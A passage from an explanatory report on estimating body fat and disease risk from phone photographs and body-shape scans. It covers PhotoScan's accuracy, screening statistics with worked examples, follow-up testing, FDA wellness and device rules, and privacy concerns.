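PhotoScan is the most thoroughly tested recent system of this kind. Zhou and colleagues at Google Research designed it to work from phone photographs of a person's front and side, plus their sex, height and weight. The software uses height to determine scale, which a photograph alone doesn't provide.

PhotoScan estimates body fat as a percentage of weight and two fat ratios. The android-to-gynoid ratio compares fat around the trunk with fat around the hips and thighs. The visceral-to-subcutaneous ratio compares the areas of the two kinds of abdominal fat.

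Like the RSNA team, the researchers had a shortage of paired data and began with medical scans. They used MRI scans of 35,323 UK Biobank participants, traced the outer surface of each body and rendered it from the front and side, with varied rotations and lighting. They then trained a network to estimate each person's DXA results from these images. For participants not used in training, its body fat estimates were off by an average of 2.01 percentage points.

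They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a smaller and more relevant set of data. They recruited 677 people who had both phone photographs and a DXA scan, then cropped the photographs and converted them to greyscale to make them look more like the MRI pictures. In the second phase of recruitment, they sought muscular people, whose BMI is misleading, and photographed people in different types of clothes.

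In cross-validation, which tests each version of the model on people it did not train on, the average error was 2.15 points of body fat. A model that used only age, sex, height and weight had an error of 3.44 points, and adding a smartwatch's electrical measurement of the body reduced it to 2.91.

The error was almost the same, at 2.13 points, in the final test on 132 people from a separate study. This is good evidence that a model can learn from medical scans of people lying down and then work on photographs of people standing up, at least after fine-tuning. Google's result doesn't show that the RSNA model could do the same without any phone data.

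PhotoScan was less impressive on visceral fat. In the separate study, its estimates of the visceral-to-subcutaneous ratio were off by 0.085 on average, compared with 0.101 for the model that used only basic facts. The ratio averaged only about 0.3. Most of the improvement was in men, whose average error fell from 0.148 to 0.110. In women it fell only from 0.078 to 0.073, and among the women in the fine-tuning group, PhotoScan did slightly worse than the basic-facts model.

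The errors for both fat ratios were lower in the separate study than in the fine-tuning group. Zhou and Metwally (2026) explain in *Seeing beyond BMI* that the separate study included more women, whose ratios vary less. The lower errors therefore don't mean that PhotoScan works better on new people. Error in body fat was higher for Black participants (2.85 points) than for White participants (2.21 points), but only 11 Black people took part.

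### Predicting insulin resistance from photographs

In the insulin-resistance test described earlier, Zhou and colleagues multiplied each person's fasting insulin by their fasting glucose, divided by 405, and counted a result above 2.9 as insulin resistant. The 132 participants made 195 visits, 47 of which had results above 2.9.

| Information used | AUROC for insulin resistance |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and BMI | 69.2% |
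| Age, sex and BMI, plus waist and hip measurements | 73.7% |
| Age, sex and BMI, plus PhotoScan | 76.0% |
| Age, sex and BMI, plus DXA | 77.3% |

A tape measure provided about two-thirds of PhotoScan's improvement over age, sex and BMI (4.5 of the 6.8 points). The researchers didn't test PhotoScan directly against the tape, and with so few participants, the 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

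The visceral-to-subcutaneous ratio contributed little to the prediction. BMI had the most influence, followed by the android-to-gynoid ratio, which depends on the hips and thighs that a scan of the abdomen would largely miss. PhotoScan's success with insulin resistance therefore supports the RSNA model only indirectly, and the RSNA model might do better if it also measured the hips.

The participants were also healthier than the RSNA patients. Google excluded people with heart failure, severe high blood pressure or uncontrolled diabetes, and anyone taking diabetes drugs. The result is therefore more relevant to early screening, but it provides no evidence about most of the RSNA model's 13 outcomes. Zhou and Metwally describe PhotoScan as a research prototype.

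### Whether a second scan gives the same answer

Anyone who uses a phone to follow their fat over time needs to know how much the result changes when their body hasn't. Researchers measure this by scanning people twice in quick succession. A common statistic is the technical error of measurement, which Tinsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Smartphone three-dimensional imaging for body composition assessment using non-rigid avatar reconstruction*, used in assessing a phone app in a study of 131 adults. For n people, with a difference d between each person's two results, it is:

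TEM = √(Σd² / 2n)

Suppose a phone estimates visceral fat area twice for each of three people, and the two results differ by 10, 6 and 8 square centimetres. The squares of these differences add up to 200, so the technical error is √(200/6), or 5.8 square centimetres. The user could be fairly confident that a later change was real only if it exceeded about 2.8 times this error, or 16 square centimetres. That threshold is 11% of the average visceral fat area in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection.

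The RSNA team has not reported this figure for its prototype. Zhou and colleagues cite a technical error below 1% for DXA when technicians position people strictly. That standard is hard to meet for someone holding a phone at home.

Google photographed people in two poses, with the phone on the floor and at table height, and the average error in body fat changed by only about 0.1 points. That is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't show that each person got the same estimate every time. If a person's estimate were 2 points too high in one pose and 2 points too low in the other, the error would be the same size in both, but the estimates would differ by 4 points. The study also provides little evidence about tracking weight loss, because only 10 of the 132 participants lost 3% of their body weight.

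The Fenland researchers had better data on change. They followed 5,733 people for an average of 6.7 years, and their estimates of change in visceral fat correlated with DXA measurements at 0.74. The typical error in the change was 0.26 kilograms, less than the 0.37 kilograms for a single estimate at the later visit. Much of the error must therefore be the same at both visits and cancel out. A person whose build makes the model overestimate their visceral fat could still learn whether it was rising. But these estimates came from DXA outlines and tape measurements, so a phone would probably add errors that don't cancel.

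### Comparing the methods

Zhou and colleagues also summarise three other studies of phone photographs. Majmudar and colleagues (2022) reported an average error of 2.16 points of body fat in 134 adults wearing minimal, close-fitting clothes. Ferreira and colleagues (2025) reported an error of 1.56 points in 1,273 people in bathing clothes, but did not test their model on a separate group. Graybeal and colleagues (2023) found a typical error of about 5 points in 102 people. The app they tested underestimated body fat in people with a lot of it and overestimated it in people with little.

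| Study | Input | Reference | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA model (Hall) | Abdominal outline from CT | CT | 24,913 scans | AUROC of 95.1% for visceral obesity |
| *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* | DXA outline, height, waist and hip size | DXA | 119 people | Correlation of 0.94 for visceral fat |
| Same study, phone app | Four phone photographs | DXA | The same 119 people | Correlation of 0.85 for visceral fat |
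| PhotoScan (Zhou and colleagues) | Front and side photographs, sex, height and weight | DXA | 132 people | Average error of 2.13 points of body fat |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Phone photographs | DXA | 1,273 people | Average error of 1.56 points of body fat |
| Majmudar and colleagues | Phone photographs | DXA | 134 people | Average error of 2.16 points of body fat |

Only the two rows for the same 119 people can be compared directly. The other rows differ in what they measure as well as in accuracy. Total body fat is easier to estimate than visceral fat, and an AUROC can't be compared directly with an average error.

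Correlations also depend on how much the people in a study differ from one another. A typical error of 0.29 kilograms in estimating visceral fat corresponds to an R² of about 66% in a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilograms, like the 119 phone volunteers. In the main Fenland group, where the standard deviation was 0.8 kilograms, the same error would give an R² of about 87%.

The choice of reference affects the results too. DXA only estimates visceral fat, so a phone model that matched it perfectly would reproduce its errors. Measurements also vary somewhat between DXA machines. *Reference method matters* found that how closely a phone app's body-fat estimates matched DXA depended on which DXA system the researchers used.

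## What screening by body shape would require

According to the RSNA announcement that Healthcare in Europe published, Pyrros wants to use the model to find disease early in people who would not otherwise have a CT. That would be screening, which means testing people who have not gone to a doctor with a complaint. Most of them don't have the disease, so even a fairly accurate test can flag more healthy people than ill ones.

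### A worked example with 10,000 adults

Suppose 10,000 adults have a body scan and 200 of them (2%) have heart failure. Suppose also that the model achieves the same AUROC that Hall reports for the Stanford CT patients, 79.9%, and that its scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the disease. The two groups' average scores are then 1.19 standard deviations apart.

A cut-off that correctly rules out 90% of people without heart failure is 1.28 standard deviations above their average score. It is also slightly above the average score of people with heart failure, so only 46% of them score higher. At this cut-off, the model identifies about 92 of the 200 people with heart failure and misses about 108. It also wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 people without the disease.

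The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

About 9% of the people flagged for heart failure would have it (0.0092 / (0.0092 + 0.098)).

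The same calculation gives very different results for other conditions. The prevalences below are illustrative, and the cut-off is always set so that 90% of people without the condition test negative.

| Condition | AUROC | Assumed prevalence | Cases flagged | Others flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral obesity | 95.1% | 30% | 2,565 of 3,000 | 700 of 7,000 | 79% |
| Osteoporosis | 83.6% | 10% | 540 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 38% |
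| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | 72.0% | 4% | 130 of 400 | 960 of 9,600 | 12% |
| Heart failure | 79.9% | 2% | 92 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 9% |

The model's positive predictive value (PPV) for visceral obesity is high mostly because the condition is common. If only 2% of people had it, the PPV would be 15%, even with an AUROC of 95.1%.

A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more cases. If the model cleared 99% of people without heart failure, it would flag 98 of them and the PPV would rise to about 21%, but it would catch only 25 of the 200 cases. Some of the 200 already know they have heart failure, so there would be fewer new diagnoses than cases caught. If half of the 200 already know, the original cut-off would find about 46 new cases alongside the 980 false alarms.

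Reporting many outcomes increases false alarms. If each of the model's 13 outcomes had a cut-off that cleared 90% of healthy people, and the errors were independent, about 75% of entirely healthy people would get at least one flag. The true figure would be lower, because all 13 predictions come from the same measurements and would often be wrong together, but it would still be well above 10%.

The Apple Watch already screens people in a similar way. Its hypertension feature, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025, uses an optical sensor to look for signs of high blood pressure over 30 days. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives its sensitivity as 41.2% and its specificity as 92.3%, which is close to the hypothetical heart-failure example. Jordana Cohen and colleagues applied those figures to US adults with no diagnosis of high blood pressure and calculated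 a PPV of 69.1%, according to HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension*. This PPV is much higher than in the heart-failure example because nearly 30% of those adults had high blood pressure.

The meaning of an alert also depends on age. ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports that an alert raises the probability of high blood pressure from 14% to 47% in people under 30, and from 45% to 81% in people aged 60 or over. In the older group, someone who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having high blood pressure. A 65-year-old who gets no blood pressure warning from a body-shape app could be falsely reassured in the same way.

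### What a flagged person would do next

For suspected heart failure, a doctor would usually start with a blood test for natriuretic peptides, hormones that a strained heart releases. A high result would lead to an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. If the blood test detected 90% of cases and cleared 75% of people without heart failure, 328 of the 1,072 people flagged in the example would go on to an echocardiogram, and about 83 of them would have heart failure. One in four is a reasonable yield for an echocardiogram, but the programme would still have missed 117 of the original 200 cases.

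A doctor could also use an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) describes FDA-cleared software that detects weak pumping from a routine ECG. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays about $136 per assessment. At that rate, testing all 1,072 flagged people would cost about $146,000, not counting any echocardiograms.

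The ECG software is designed to detect hearts that pump out 40% or less of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. Many people with heart failure have hearts that pump normally but fill poorly. This form is closely linked to obesity, so a body-shape model may be particularly likely to flag these people, but the ECG software would miss them. Fewer drugs are known to help them than to help people with weak pumping, so finding them early may do less good.

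US doctors already have advice on whom to test for other conditions. Much of it comes from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that weighs the evidence for preventive care.

| Condition | Task Force recommendation | Test that confirms it | Who might gain from a body scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Blood test for people aged 35 to 70 with a BMI of 25 or more (2021) | HbA1c or fasting blood sugar | People with a lower BMI, or under 35 |
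| High blood pressure | Measurement for all adults (2021) | Cuff readings in the clinic and outside it | People who rarely have a reading |
| Osteoporosis | Bone scan for women aged 65 and over, and for younger women past menopause at higher risk (2025) | DXA | Possibly men, for whom the Task Force found too little evidence |
| Heart failure | None | Echocardiogram | People whose symptoms nobody has investigated |

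A 40-year-old man with a BMI of 28 should have a diabetes blood test whatever his scan shows. The scan could change the care of a 40-year-old man with a BMI of 24 and a lot of visceral fat, because the BMI rule leaves him out. People like him are the best argument for using the model in diabetes screening, but the team has not published the model's accuracy in people with a normal BMI.

The case is weaker for high blood pressure, because a cuff measures it directly in a few minutes, costs little, and fits in any pharmacy that has room for a body scanner. ICT&health's *Study questions effectiveness of Apple Watch hypertension alerts* notes that guidelines already recommend regular cuff readings, particularly from the age of 40. Adam Bress, one of Cohen's co-authors, advises following up a watch alert with a careful cuff reading in the clinic and then readings at home or from a portable monitor,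 according to University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension*.

For osteoporosis, the main danger is that a low score discourages someone from having a test they need. A 67-year-old woman should have a DXA scan even if her score is low, because the model would miss 46% of cases at the cut-off in the example.

Visceral obesity is the condition the model detects best, but detecting it would change treatment the least. After a CT or MRI confirmed it, the doctor would recommend diet, exercise and perhaps weight-loss drugs, as they already would for most people with a large waist. Someone of normal weight might learn of a new problem but couldn't easily get the most effective drugs, GLP-1s, to treat it. US approvals of these drugs for weight loss cover people with obesity, or with overweight and a related illness, and doctors usually judge obesity and overweight by BMI.

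The model also estimates the probability of death. A doctor can't confirm the estimate with another test or treat it directly, so it would be useful only if it led to a search for particular diseases. An app that showed users the estimate without that follow-up could frighten them for no benefit.

### Criteria for a screening programme

Doctors still judge screening programmes largely by ten criteria that James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. The condition should be an important health problem with a detectable early stage and an accepted treatment. The test should be suitable and acceptable. Doctors should agree on whom to treat, clinics should have the capacity to diagnose and treat them, and the cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending. Some national bodies, including the UK's, now also look for trials showing that screening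 reduces illness or death.

Screening with the body-shape model easily meets some of these criteria. Heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease are important health problems and often have a detectable early stage. The scan is quick and harmless, though some people will not want to expose their abdomen to a camera.

The test's suitability depends on the condition, so a single verdict on all 13 outcomes would make little sense. A PPV of 12% might be acceptable for diabetes, where the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but it would be much harder to justify if the next step were a CT scan. If age, BMI and waist size identify the same people, a programme could skip the body-shape scan.

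Even for visceral fat itself, doctors don't agree on whom to treat. Japanese doctors use a cut-off of 100 square centimetres on a CT slice, but US doctors have no equivalent standard. The average in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection was well above that, so the Japanese cut-off would classify a large share of those patients as having too much visceral fat. The team would have to show that people above its chosen cut-off benefit from treatment.

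### Benefits and harms

The phone scan uses no ionising radiation, so people could repeat it as often as they liked. This is a large advantage over CT, but healthy people's usual alternatives are a tape measure, a blood pressure cuff and a blood test, which don't use radiation either. The advantage would also shrink if doctors responded to high scores by ordering CT scans.

Low cost is a stronger argument. Software on an existing phone costs almost nothing per scan, and it could help a clinic without scanners or laboratories decide which patients to send to a distant hospital. But many cheaper phones lack a 3D sensor, and the scan is the cheapest part of a screening programme. Someone also has to pay for follow-up tests, which may be scarce where resources are limited.

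A phone could also reach people who don't visit doctors. Bress has made a similar argument for the Apple Watch, saying that an alert is good if it gets people to have their blood pressure measured and treated. Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* is more sceptical. It works through an example with a PPV of 56%, then argues that the exact figures don't matter much because a notification may not make it any easier to see a primary care doctor. That objection seems right for people who can't get an appointment, but less so for people who have never thought to make one. A pilot programme could measure how many people are in each group.

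False alarms take time and money and cause worry. In the heart-failure example, 980 people without the disease would need at least one more test for the programme to catch 92 cases. The follow-up can be as minor as a blood test, and some of those 980 people would have another condition worth treating, such as high blood pressure. But to count that as a benefit, the team would have to show that the scan finds such people more efficiently than offering everyone a blood pressure check.

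Overdiagnosis, a different harm, occurs when a test correctly finds a condition that would never have caused the person trouble. RSNA reported a link between visceral fat and later diabetes, which supports warning people early, but most people with high visceral fat will not develop diabetes in the next few years. If doctors treat everyone with high visceral fat as a patient, many will spend years taking drugs or worrying about a disease they were never going to get. Advice to exercise more carries little risk, so this objection applies mainly to drugs and repeated testing.

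No trial has tested whether screening by body shape improves health, but the ADDITION-Cambridge trial of diabetes screening, published in 2012, gives some reason for caution. Researchers used a risk score from medical records to choose about 20,000 people at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. Some general practices invited these patients for blood tests and others did not. After about ten years, death rates were no lower in the practices that screened. The RSNA team proposes a very similar approach, using body shape instead of medical records to calculate the score. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from earlier diagnosis, because few of those invited turned out to have diabetes, deaths are only one measure of benefit, and treatments have since improved.

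A trial large enough to show whether screening improves health would be expensive. Suppose 1% of unscreened people would go into hospital with heart failure over several years, and screening would lower this to 0.9%. Researchers would need about 148,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could compare how many people in each group get a correct new diagnosis and start treatment. That would be fairly convincing evidence for a condition whose treatment is already known to work, such as high blood pressure, but much less convincing for visceral fat in people of normal weight.

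### How the FDA would treat a body-shape app

The FDA has not cleared the team's prototype. Whether a future version would need clearance depends mainly on what its maker claims it does. Under the agency's *General Wellness* guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, FDA staff do not intend to apply medical device rules to low-risk products intended only for general wellness. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies rely on it when they decide how to sell a product.

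An app that tracked body measurements to help someone manage their weight could qualify as a wellness product, but one that claimed to diagnose obesity would not. The FDA also allows some wellness products to estimate bodily quantities with light or other non-invasive sensors. The company must have validated any numbers that resemble those doctors use. An estimate of visceral fat in square centimetres would probably need validation.

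The disease predictions would put the app outside the policy. The policy excludes products that mention specific diseases on their screens or in their advertising, are meant for screening, or are claimed by the company to have clinical accuracy, so a company could not advertise a wellness app with Pyrros's phrase "imaging-quality health screening". The app could suggest that a user might benefit from seeing a health professional, but it could not name a disease or call the result abnormal.

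A company could therefore leave out the 13 disease probabilities and sell the rest as a wellness product, with much less evidence than a medical device needs. The FDA warns in the guidance that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* reports that two recent papers in the medical journal *JAMA* suggested such products may need closer regulation.

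The FDA has already moved the boundary between wellness products and medical devices for blood pressure. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. The agency then regarded blood pressure estimates as inherently tied to diagnosis, according to *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026). Whoop changed the feature and its labelling. On 17 June 2026 the FDA cited the new guidance and agreed not to enforce the device rules against the modified version (FDA, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2026). The decision covers only that product, but it suggests that a company could also offer a visceral fat estimate for wellness if it avoided references to disease in the product and its marketing.

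The medical route would be slower. Hall (2026) reported on 6 October, in *FDA Clears MRI-Based AI Software for Body Composition Analysis*, that SwiftSight Body Composition had received 510(k) clearance, which a company gets by showing that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The software measures visceral fat, subcutaneous fat and muscle on an MRI scan that takes less than five minutes, and compares the results with those of people of the same age and sex. Innolitics' *Prenuvo Body Composition* describes another MRI product, intended for clinicians to use in adults.

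Both products measure tissue visible in the image, whereas the body-shape model infers hidden tissue, so its makers would probably find it harder to argue that it is equivalent. They might find a closer match among devices that estimate body composition from electrical resistance. Innolitics' *MNW · Analyzer, Body Composition* shows that these don't need premarket notification if their makers don't intend them to diagnose or treat anything. It is unclear whether the FDA would put a phone scan in that category.

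The nearest existing category for the disease predictions is probably software that alerts doctors or users to signs of heart disease. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists types that detect reduced pumping, high blood pressure and several other conditions, all in the FDA's middle risk class. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) includes the formal classification notice among its September entries. The first product in the category, Viz HCM, checks ECGs for one disease. Doctors use it alongside normal care and can't use it to rule the disease out. Since the FDA reviews each intended use, the RSNA team would probably need separate evidence for each disease it wanted to name, and might do best to start with one.

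The team might also consider the FDA's exemption for some software that helps doctors make decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the FDA is more likely to treat software as a medical device if doctors can't see how it reaches its results. A neural network that turns 165 measurements into a probability of kidney disease would be a poor candidate for that exemption.

### Privacy, insurers and employers

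US legal protection for a phone scan of someone's bare abdomen, and for the disease estimates based on it, depends on who holds the data. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. It would normally cover a scan in a doctor's clinic, but it often wouldn't cover the same scan in an app that someone downloaded themselves. Some states have stricter laws for such apps.

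Insurers and employers could be interested in the results. US health insurers can't charge ill people more for individual coverage, but life insurers can generally take health into account. Employers face limits on medical examinations, with an exception for voluntary health programmes, where a quick body scan might seem easy to add. These uses are still hypothetical, since the prototype is not on the market. They would be particularly unfair to people the model wrongly flagged, because an insurer might act on the score without paying for the test that would correct it.

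The team could reduce the privacy risk by running the model on the phone and deleting the 3D scan straight away. Deleting the scan but keeping the 165 measurements would protect people less, since a company could later run a new model on the measurements to estimate people's risk of diseases they hadn't agreed to be tested for.
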